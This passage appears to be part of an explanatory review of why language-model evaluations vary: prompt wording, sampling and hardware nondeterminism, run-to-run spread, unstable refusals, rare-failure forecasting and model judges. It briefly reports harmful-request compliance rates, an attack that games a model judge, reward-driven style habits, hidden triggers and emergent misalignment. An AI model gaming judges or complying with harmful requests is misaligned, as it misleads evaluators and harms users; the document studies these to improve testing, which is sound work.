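On MATH, where the scoring program recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, the judge made no difference. The problem is therefore rigid matching, which a well-designed program can avoid. Using a judge also introduces a weakness, because *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found on a small set of questions that rewording a judge's instructions can change its verdicts.

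Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity may be more an artifact of evaluation than a flaw in the models. Their evidence is strong for average scores, but the results in the last column are less reassuring for anyone who depends on a particular answer. Over all six benchmarks, 27% of questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others, and on GPQA Diamond nearly half were. Random sampling cannot explain this, because the software always chose the most likely token. The average can stay the same when about as many answers go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored 76.3% on a test of common misconceptions with the original questions and 73.7% when the researchers took the majority verdict over paraphrases. We can't tell from that small drop how many individual answers changed.

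Rigid scoring is sometimes the right choice. In one of Alkaeed's examples, the prompt asks for a diagnosis in a fixed data format with a field called "answer". When a few words in the prompt are replaced with synonyms, the model still gives the right diagnosis but names the field "My answer is". A hospital program that looks for the "answer" field would then find no diagnosis, even though a doctor could still understand the reply.

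### What newer models still get wrong

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, separated the difficulty of questions from the effect of wording. They altered the questions of eight benchmarks with typos, stray characters, added phrases and paraphrases, and recorded whether each answer was right (1) or wrong (0). The variance of those results has two parts:

```
total variance = variance between questions
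               + average variance between versions of one question
```

Suppose a model takes a 100-question test under several wordings of the instruction. It gets 60 questions right under every wording, 20 wrong under every wording, and the other 20 right under half the wordings. Its accuracy is 70%, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Each of the last 20 questions has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 across wordings and the other 80 have none, so the average over the whole test is 0.05. Wording therefore accounts for 24% of the total variance. If 42 questions varied this way and accuracy stayed the same, wording would account for half.

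Wording accounted for about half the variance in most of the open models that Romanou and colleagues tested, and for more than about 25% in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These are upper limits, because the researchers ran each wording only once and some answers might have changed if they had repeated the same prompt. The commercial models also had less total variance, so a quarter of it represents fewer changed answers than the same share would in a weaker model.

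How far accuracy fell depended heavily on the kind of change. The table gives the drop, in percentage points, under the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, spacing and missing words | Stray characters around the prompt | Added phrases or personas | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
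| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases did little harm to any model except GPT-5, while typos and similar damage hurt all of them. Each figure is for the worst change in its group, so a typical change would do less harm. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suspect it may have made the questions easier by tidying them. A single change of any kind altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. Written reasoning helped only slightly, reducing the average drop for Claude Opus 4.5 under three kinds of damage from 2.79 points to 2.38.

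To find out which models are least sensitive, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models. Instead of counting changed answers, they measured how words in a question combine to affect the log-odds of the right answer. In "He is a green hand", for example, "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither word means alone. Masking words in turn isolates this joint effect:

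```
joint effect = v(both words) − v("green" only) − v("hand" only) + v(neither)
```

Here v is the log-odds with only those words visible. Qin and colleagues computed such effects for all combinations of words, then changed small details of the template, such as capital letters, and measured how much the strong effects changed. On their scale, 0 means no change and 2 means every effect reversed. The models scored between 1.27 and 1.75.

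Models tended to be less sensitive to how the prompt was written if they were fine-tuned on instructions, had more weights, used all their weights on every token, or were given worked examples in the prompt. For most models, the first worked example helped much more than later ones. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights on each token, may be more sensitive because a change of format can make the router send the same question to different experts.

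These results don't translate directly into numbers of wrong answers. Most of the strong effects changed considerably even when the answer stayed the same, although models with lower scores tended to answer more consistently. The benefit of size may not be general. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studied models that score a robot's progress from images and found that larger ones were often more sensitive to wording. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 more consistent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less consistent.

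A model's accuracy on a task may predict how much wording changes its answers better than its size does. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) ran nine open models on six datasets under 24 configurations, which varied the wording, the worked examples, the temperature and stray characters. A model counted as consistent on an item only if it gave the same answer under all 24. Average accuracy accounted for 92.4% of the variation in consistency. On film reviews, where the models were 95% to 97% accurate, they were consistent on 81% to 94% of items.

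Some of this relationship is automatic, since a model that is nearly always right must usually give the same answer. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues allow for that by calculating how consistent a model would be if it had the same chance of success on every question and in every configuration. For the film reviews, the result was only 33% to 54%. But questions differ in difficulty, so almost any real model would be more consistent than that. Accuracy also doesn't explain all the differences in consistency between models. On BoolQ, OpenAI's two open models were within a point of each other in accuracy, yet the larger was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%.

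Alkaeed's main results look mild in this light, although the study's summary calls the sensitivity unacceptable. Five older models, including GPT-3.5 and several trained on medical text, answered about 100 exam questions. Restructuring the sentences lowered scores from about 98–99% to 94–95%, a drop of about five answers. The study's conclusion calls these scores accuracy, but the study defines them as the share of valid responses, so it is unclear how many diagnoses changed. At least one change was serious, though, as a model diagnosed a smoker's chronic lung disease as fluid on the lungs after a rewording.

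### Judgments without an answer key

People also ask models for advice on questions that have no agreed answer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. One model wrote nearly 30,000 altered versions that kept the central conflict. Four others then decided whether the narrator, the other person, both or neither was at fault, with the option of giving no verdict.

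The table shows how often the verdict changed. The first row gives the share of dilemmas on which three runs of the same prompt did not all give the same verdict. The last two rows come from a smaller test with 100 unaltered dilemmas.

| What changed | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% |
| A minor detail or sentence | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% |
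| A remark that hints at who is to blame | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% |
| The narrator's point of view | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% |
| Explanation before verdict | 21.0% | 13.0% | 27.0% | 30.0% |
| Same instructions, moved to the system message | 39.0% | 11.0% | 19.0% | 21.0% |

On average, minor edits changed verdicts no more than rerunning the same prompt did. Retelling the story in neutral first-person or third-person prose had a much larger effect. The retold story describes the same conflict, though a model might reasonably judge a plea on a forum differently from a neutral report. Moving the instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers put standing instructions, changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, even though it added no information about the conflict.

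Remarks about blame could have the opposite effect to the one intended. One man described questioning his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which made her anxious. When he ended by asking whether he was in the wrong, three of the four models blamed nobody. When the last line was instead "I don't think I did anything wrong here", those three blamed him.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested whether a model's uncertainty about the original dilemma predicts which verdicts will change. They ran the original prompt 15 times on 200 dilemmas and calculated

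```
uncertainty = −(1 / log 5) × sum over verdicts of  p × log p
```

where p is the share of runs that gave a verdict. The result is 0 if all runs agree and 1 if the five verdicts are equally common. A split of 11 runs to 3 gives 0.32. They calculated uncertainty from 14 runs and counted changes against the remaining one, so that the same run did not affect both numbers. The correlation between uncertainty and the rate of changed verdicts ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. At an uncertainty of 0.05, the estimated chance of a change was 15% to 25%, and at 0.4 it was 35% to 55%.

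Repeating a prompt helps to find fragile verdicts, but it accounts for only about 5% to 24% of the differences between dilemmas. It helps least with GPT-4.1, which nearly always gives the same verdict and so shows little sign of uncertainty. This illustrates why *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) warns that a model's uncertainty under one wording may not reflect its uncertainty about the question.

Rewording a dilemma doesn't always change a model's judgment. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models whether they would first protect a living being or an object, such as a dog in a raincoat or an unframed watercolour in the rain. Across 262 paraphrased dilemmas, it found no reliable change in how often they put the living being first. This result is an average over many dilemmas, and the paraphrases kept the same form of question.

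### What one wording can show

A tester who has used one wording can forecast the average score for other clean wordings fairly well if the model is recent, the task is familiar and the scoring accepts any correct answer. The forecast is less reliable for tasks that depend on detailed instructions and for hard questions, where near-ties between possible answers are probably more common. In *p1* (2026), changing the system prompt affected scores more than random sampling did on an instruction-following test, but less than random sampling did on competition mathematics. Single verdicts on moral questions are even harder to forecast, because they can change even when the same instructions are just moved to a different position.

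Newer models seem less sensitive to formatting than those of 2023, but comparing the 76-point and half-point figures is not a fair measure of progress because they come from different models, tasks and scoring methods. For Gemma-2, better scoring alone removed nearly all the variation in the average.

A correct answer to one wording of a question shows that the model can answer it, but not how often it will answer correctly when other people word the question differently. If the model fails on one in ten of the wordings users choose, a tester would need to try 29 of them at random for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) recommends testing small models with different wordings on tasks they can only just do reliably.

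Which wordings a developer tests matters as much as how many. Paraphrases written by another model are usually neat and complete, while users make typos, leave things out and tell the story from their own side. A sample of real messages would cover these differences better than any number of such paraphrases, but a developer has no such sample until people start using the product.

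## Why can one model answer the same request differently?

A finished model with a fixed prompt can still give many different answers, because the software that runs it usually picks each token at random. The model supplies the odds. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a number, called a logit, that is higher the better the token fits the text so far. A formula known as the softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the temperature, T, sets how strongly those probabilities favour the highest logits. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, write it in this form, where y_i is the logit of token i:

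```
P(token i) = exp(y_i / T) / sum over all tokens j of exp(y_j / T)
```

Suppose that only three tokens could follow "The sky was":

| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| grey | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| red | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, a number up to 0.665 gives "clear", one from there to 0.910 gives "grey", and a higher one gives "red". A draw of 0.8 would give "grey" at a temperature of 1 but "clear" at 0.5. Many services also exclude the least likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 and a temperature of 1, it would drop "red".

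The software repeats this random choice for every token, so a small chance of choosing a less likely token at each step adds up quickly. If the most likely token had a 99% chance at every step, the software would choose it every time in only 37% of 100-token answers.

Developers could avoid this variation by always taking the most likely token, but the text may be worse. ICLR Blogposts' *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models* describes how this made language models repeat themselves in loops, because each repetition of a phrase made the phrase more probable. It can also reduce accuracy. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. With the simpler of two sets of tools, an open model called DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at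 zero. Another model, Devstral-2, did about equally well at 0.2 and at zero, so the best temperature depends on the model.

### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same answer

At a temperature of zero, the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest probability. The same prompt should then always give the same text, but often it doesn't. The cause is rounding, as it probably was for the training runs that differed despite sharing a seed. With a limited number of digits, the order of the additions can change a sum. In this example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros:

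```
(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0
0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1
```

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change the huge number, so it is lost. In a language model, adding numbers in a different order can slightly change the logits. This usually makes no difference, but it can if two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a differently configured system, the same model with the same text assigned "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it continued with "have" instead.

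Researchers have disagreed about why the order changes. Yuan and colleagues point to the many parallel threads of a graphics processor, which may finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, thinks this is mostly wrong for models that are already trained. It repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor and got identical results. It argues instead that a server batches requests from many users, and the fastest way to split up the sums depends on the size of the batch. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the service is, although not on what the other users write.

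The experiments by Yuan and colleagues also fit this account, because they deliberately changed the batch size and the hardware. A small check by Atil and colleagues fits it too. They saw accuracy differ by up to 15% between identical runs on commercial services, but got fully repeatable results when they ran one of the models on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations.

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The first 102 tokens were the same in every answer. At the next token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are true, but the model was now computing each later token from different text. By the end there were 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

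Longer answers have more near-ties, so models that write out long reasoning are affected most. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups that differed in processor type, number of processors and batch size. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of a reasoning model with 7 billion weights had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, or nearly three problems. The standard deviation was below 2 points for the two models that did not write long reasoning. On a larger set of mathematics problems, over 90% of the reasoning model's answers diverged at some point, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 1 point.

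### Repeatable is not the same as predictable

One way to make the answers repeatable is to use numbers with more digits. The models above used a 16-bit format with between two and three significant digits. When Yuan and colleagues switched to a 32-bit format with about seven, the share of answers that diverged fell from over 90% to 2.2%, but memory use and running time doubled. Storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32 used 34% less memory than the full 32-bit version and was almost as consistent.

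Thinking Machines Lab instead made the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first repeatable version and 42 after some improvement. The company had not tried hard to make it fast, so the slowdown may shrink. The method also gives identical results only on processors of the same type. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a system that gives identical results across different types.

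The batch alone seems to have little effect on safety. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* estimates that about 0.16% of answers really changed in behaviour with the batch. In a retest of 55 cases chosen because they had seemed to change, the label changed again in 22 with the standard software and in none with the repeatable version.

As with an exact replay of a training run, repeatability doesn't tell anyone what the model will answer the first time. It can also make a result look more certain than it is. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) fixed the seed of the random draws, which is separate from the training seed, and ran the same test repeatedly. The average score soon settled because the runs were largely copies of each other. With a different seed, it settled at a different value, and some seeds made a small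 model look as good as a larger one.

### How much a score moves between runs

A model's average score over many runs is quite predictable, even though its score on a single run is not. Zhu and colleagues ran a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights 64 times on AIME 2024, with the same settings each time. The test has 30 questions, so each answer is worth 3.3 percentage points and a few lucky answers can look like progress. Some runs scored 20.0% (6 correct answers) and others 43.3% (13). The average was 31.2%, and it was 31.2% again when they repeated all 64 runs. For four models on three tests, no such average moved by more than 1.4 points.

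They also calculate how many runs, N, a tester needs for the average to be within ε points of its long-run value with 90% confidence:

```
N ≥ (1.645 × s / ε)²
```

Here s is the standard deviation between runs. For the 1.5-billion-weight model on AIME 2024, a margin of 1 point takes 93 runs, which corresponds to an s of about 5.9 points. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, the same model needs only 26 runs for that margin. More runs average out only the random variation between runs, so they can't show how the model would do on 30 other problems.

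A buyer may care more about the next run than about the long-run average. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, recommend a prediction interval for this. After n runs with average m, the average of n′ further runs should fall, 95% of the time, within

```
m ± t × s × √(1/n + 1/n′)
```

where t is a constant that depends on n (about 2.26 for ten runs). With the fuller of their two sets of tools, Bjarnason and colleagues measured an average of 34.4% for DeepSWE-preview over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. One more run should therefore score between about 30.8% and 38.0%. Across all their agents, the best and worst of ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and temperature zero did not narrow the gap. A developer who reports a gain of 2 or 3 points from a single run may have found nothing but luck.

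Agents have more chances to diverge than chatbots do, because each command changes what they read next. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs on the same problem often split within the first few percent of their tokens and then pursued different solutions. If an agent has a probability p of solving a task, then over k independent attempts

```
chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k
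chance of succeeding every time = p^k
```

If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance of solving each problem, it would solve 88% of them at least once in five attempts and only 0.5% all five times. It actually solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% all five times. Its chance of success therefore varies a lot between problems. It solves some almost always and many almost never, and its results on the rest vary by chance from run to run. A user needs repeated runs to tell these groups apart.

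Agents differ in how many tasks they pass on some runs and fail on others. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five repeats, but only 12 of them every time. Its average score hardly moved, because gains on some tasks cancelled losses on others. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two runs of one model at temperature zero on 980 web development tasks, and 11.5% of the tasks changed between pass and fail. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) found that an agent's score on a single task typically varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points between runs, while its average over all tasks varied by 0.6 to 3.9 points and the ranking of the agents stayed nearly the same.

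A model's results can also vary little between runs. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures how quickly agents operate a computer, OpenAI's Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 42 of 50 tasks and in none of the runs on six. Whether it earned full credit varied on only the other two tasks, so one run was enough to predict the next almost perfectly.

### Refusals that change from one sample to the next

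Safety testers often send each harmful request once and record whether the model refused. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 such requests to four open models, 20 times each, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got different labels across the 20 runs. One differing label was enough for a request to count, so more samples would have raised these percentages.

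The judge's label varied among five answers to the same request on 5% to 12% of requests at temperature zero and on 13% to 24% at a temperature of 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, one answer matched the majority of the five 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% of the time at a temperature of 1. The judge caused some of this variation. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to 154 of the requests, but the judge labelled nine of those sets inconsistently.

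The unstable requests were mostly borderline. By Larsen's measure, a request was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. This was true of 89% of requests involving copyrighted text and none of the 15 requests about self-harm. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the share of requests with any change fell from 24.9% to 11.4% on average. A single test therefore predicts a clear refusal fairly well but a borderline one poorly. All four models were small, with 7 to 12 billion weights, so the rates may differ in commercial systems.

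### Behaviour that no test has shown

Twenty samples can reveal a model that wavers, but not one that misbehaves once in 100,000 answers. If a behaviour has a true rate r, the chance that n independent trials all miss it is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

```
highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / n
```

If a behaviour never appears in 1,000 trials, its true rate could still be anywhere from zero to about 0.3%, or 3,000 cases in a million uses. Lowering that upper bound to one in a million would take about 3 million trials without the behaviour appearing, all resembling the model's real use.

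In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much a small test can miss. They sent five open models 313 plainly harmful requests, without any jailbreak. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer at temperature zero | 10,000 answers at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
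| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With so many samples, even a very accurate judge can make a safe model look unsafe. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers would report at least one failure on 63% of requests to a perfectly safe model. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that this judge has a lower false-alarm rate, at least on Olmo's answers, but some of the reported failures may still be false alarms.

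Angell and colleagues also reduce the number of samples needed, using a method called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal state so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from this altered version, and correct for the change. If the altered version is 1,000 times as likely as the real one to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a case. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy, but it estimates the risk for only one exact wording. They found that ordinary rewording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude.

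A forecast for a whole deployment must therefore allow for requests that nobody has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the requests that were tested. For each one, they estimate the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, even if it has never done so. They then measure how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of requests grows. Statistical theory about extremes suggests that the logarithm of this highest probability shrinks towards zero by a constant factor each time the number of requests is multiplied by ten.

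Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a 10^−6 probability of getting a bad answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−5. The exponent has shrunk to five sixths of its size. If it shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in requests, it will be about −4.2 for the riskiest request in 10,000 and −3.5 for the riskiest in 100,000, which is a probability of about 0.03%. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test rather than to two points. The fitted line also lets them estimate the chance of at least one bad answer in the whole deployment, which can be high even if every request is low-risk. For example, a million requests that each have a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

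The method was tested on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. Forecasts of the highest risk among 90,000 requests, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of just the riskiest. An error of a factor of ten is large, but a developer who has seen no failures in n tests would otherwise have only the upper bound of 3/n on the failure rate.

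The method's forecast line depends on only ten requests, so a different test set can give quite a different forecast. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence because this takes little computation, but a model can give the same instructions in many other words. The experiments also simulated deployments only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, while real services handle billions of requests.

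The most serious limitation is the assumption that future requests will resemble the test requests. People who want harmful answers change their approach when one fails, and customers find new uses for a model. The extrapolation would also miss a hidden trigger, such as the name Michael in the German experiment, because requests without it would give no rising probabilities to extrapolate. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during deployment with the requests users send. That should catch a gradual change in how people use the model, but not a trigger that nobody has used yet.

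## How much do the results depend on the judge?

There is no answer key for a short story, a piece of advice or a refusal, so a person or a model has to judge how good or harmful each answer is. Some judges score one answer at a time against a rubric, a written list of what to look for. Others compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.

In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026) cut one to three sentences out of stories and articles and had 20 open models fill the gaps. Two people used a rubric to score a sample of 300 answers from 1 to 5 on each of fluency, faithfulness to the context, coherence with the text on both sides, consistency with the story, and informativeness. They needed about eight minutes per answer. At that rate, one person would have needed about 170,000 hours to score all of the nearly 1.3 million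 answers, so GPT-4.1-mini applied the rubric instead.

A developer can check a forecast of open-ended behaviour only against a judge's scores, so the judge's mistakes can be mistaken for the model's behaviour. Auditing the judge in Chang and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, for instance, nearly halved the estimated failure rate, though the answers hadn't changed. The choice of measure can also change which model looks best. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the judge GPT-4.1-mini gave its highest average score to Gemma-2-2B, one of the smallest models, whereas measures of similarity to the missing text favoured much larger models.

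### Why people disagree

Researchers usually check a model judge against people, but people often disagree with each other. The two people who scored the 300 answers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 for coherence but only 0.49 for consistency with the story. For larger groups of raters, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha:

```
alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)
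```

Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) calculated it for 20 collections of human ratings. When people chose between outputs from generative models, alpha was 0.28 for one set of written answers, 0.04 for videos and 0.01 for synthetic speech. A forecast of which video people in general will prefer can hardly succeed if two people agree no more often than they would by chance.

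Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness. Even a few raters who click at random can affect a ranking. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, replacing 10% of the votes with random ones could move two models by up to five places. Showing raters the same answer twice helps to catch the careless ones, because they will often give a different verdict the second time.

Careful raters can also disagree if the rubric is unclear. Suppose raters must judge whether an answer is harmful, but the rubric doesn't mention accurate information about drug doses. One rater may always count such information as harmful, and another may never do so. Both would pass a repeat test. The remedy is a better rubric. But if raters understand the question the same way and still disagree, they may have different values or tastes, and in that case neither more care nor a clearer rubric will make them agree.

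A majority vote is a fair standard when the question has a right answer and the raters make unrelated mistakes. If each of nine raters is right 70% of the time, for example, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, describes nine people who read 50 answers about state institutions and judged which country each answer favoured. Individually they agreed weakly, with an alpha of 0.38, but their combined rating had a reliability of 0.85. A standard formula gives almost exactly this result:

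```
reliability of k raters together = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)
```

Here r is the agreement between individual raters, and reliability is how closely the panel's average would match the average of another nine people from the same pool.

A panel's majority verdict can be reliable even when the public is divided. Suppose 60% of people find a joke offensive and 40% don't. The majority of a panel of nine random people will call it offensive about 73% of the time, and the majority of a panel of a thousand almost always will. The larger panel gives a more reliable label, but a developer who sees only that label can't tell that 40% of people disagree. For questions of value, it is better to report how many raters took each side.

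Pooling the raters can also hide a model's poor fit with one group. Omar and colleagues tested whether models could replace a human rater in judging the safety of chatbot conversations. Four models passed when they pooled all the raters. When they repeated the test within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race, only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. A model can fail this test because the data leave too much uncertainty, so failure alone doesn't establish that its judgements differ from the group's.

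### Two votes out of 57,477

Chatbot Arena is a public website where users enter a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every language model a score such that

```
P(model i beats model j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of i − score of j)))
```

The site chooses the scores that best fit all the votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looks for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the ranking. It estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and recalculates the scores. In a historical set of 57,477 human votes, removing two swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

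In both decisive votes, one of the GPT-4 versions had lost to a model ranked below 40th. An upset like this affects a score more than an ordinary defeat because a vote's effect depends on how far the result is from the predicted probability. If the formula gives a model a 95% chance of winning and it loses, the difference is 0.95, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal opponent.

This is a worst case, because Huang and colleagues picked the votes that mattered most. Removing two votes at random would almost certainly have changed nothing. Still, the result shows that the top two models were practically tied, so their order was weak evidence of which one users preferred. Sports rankings can be just as sensitive. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games was enough to change the top team. Comparing models by the gap between their scores is therefore safer than comparing them by rank.

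The ranking on Chatbot Arena prompts was still fragile when a model cast the votes, and removing 9 of 49,938 votes (0.02%) changed the leader. The ranking on MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions, was much more robust. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes by human experts (2.7%) or 40 of 2,400 votes by a model (1.7%). Huang and colleagues think the expert raters and better questions explain this. But MT-bench compares only six models, so the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking may just be wider.

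### What sways a model judge

A model judge receives the question, the answer and the rubric as a prompt and writes a verdict. Its verdicts can therefore vary for the same reasons as other models' answers, including the wording of the instructions and random sampling. Judges also have biases. ICLR Blogposts list preferences for answers in a certain position, longer answers, certain writing styles and concrete details such as citations and numbers. Seeing the name of the model that wrote an answer can also influence a judge.

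Position bias is the easiest to check. A judge that shared Phi-3-mini's preference for the first option might pick the first answer 60% of the time when comparing two equally good models. A model that was always shown first would then win 60% of the comparisons. Presenting every pair in both orders cancels this advantage and shows how many verdicts depend on the order.

Length is harder to correct for, because a longer answer is sometimes better. AlpacaEval, a test in which a model compares answers, reports a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if its answers were no longer than its rival's. This correction leaves other weaknesses, and Messing cites an attack by Zheng and colleagues in which answers optimised to exploit the judge reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. Style can also mislead a judge if a confident tone or neat layout earns points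 that the content doesn't deserve. In reinforcement learning, where the judge supplies the reward, training can turn a small preference of this kind into a habit in the model, as probably happened with ChatGPT's goblins.

Judges may also favour their own answers or those of related models, perhaps because they assign a higher probability to text in a familiar style. This bias is difficult to measure, since the judge's own answers may really be better. A tester needs human verdicts, or at least a second judge's scores, on the same answers. In one small comparison, Hossain and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite rescore answers that OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini had scored. The score gap between Google's Gemma-2-2B and a much larger DeepSeek model was nearly the same with both judges, so the Google judge showed no sign of favouring the Google model. However, one pair of models is very little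 evidence, and other judges may behave differently.

### Consistency and correctness

A judge can score consistently and still be wrong. In their study of emergent misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein checked their judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, by running it repeatedly on 100 completions. It gave identical scores 94% of the time. The intraclass correlation was 0.98, which means that about 98% of the variation in scores came from differences between completions and 2% from differences between runs. But when GPT-4.1-mini scored the same completions, the two judges agreed only moderately, with an alpha of 0.63. Running Claude again would not have revealed this disagreement, and the comparison doesn't show which judge was more accurate.

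The main finding probably holds even if the judge is biased, because it rests on the gap between the insecure-code and secure-code models. If the judge scored every completion a point too low, the gap would stay the same, but an error that depended on the content could change it. For example, if insecure-code models wrote more bluntly and the judge disliked bluntness, the gap would be too large. Such a bias seems unlikely to explain the large gap for DeepSeek-V3.1, but it could more easily explain the much smaller one for Qwen3-235B. The same general pattern also appeared on TruthfulQA, an existing test of truthfulness.

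Judges can agree on an average while disagreeing about individual answers. In a safety test by Messing, three model judges disagreed mainly about which answers were safe, not about the share that were safe. A forecast of a safety rate may therefore remain accurate with a different judge even when a forecast for a particular answer would not.

Rankings depend on the judge when models' scores are close. Hossain and colleagues found that the second judge reversed the order of another pair, Olmo-2-13B and Mistral-Nemo, which had scored 3.894 and 3.907 out of 5 under the same conditions in the main results. That gap of 0.013 was about as small as the variation from sampling alone. When the researchers regenerated answers to a tenth of the test with different random seeds, the average scores had standard deviations of 0.012 to 0.044. Gemma-2-2B and the DeepSeek model, whose gap remained under the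 second judge, had been 0.225 points apart. A second judge is therefore most useful for identifying differences that are too small to rely on.

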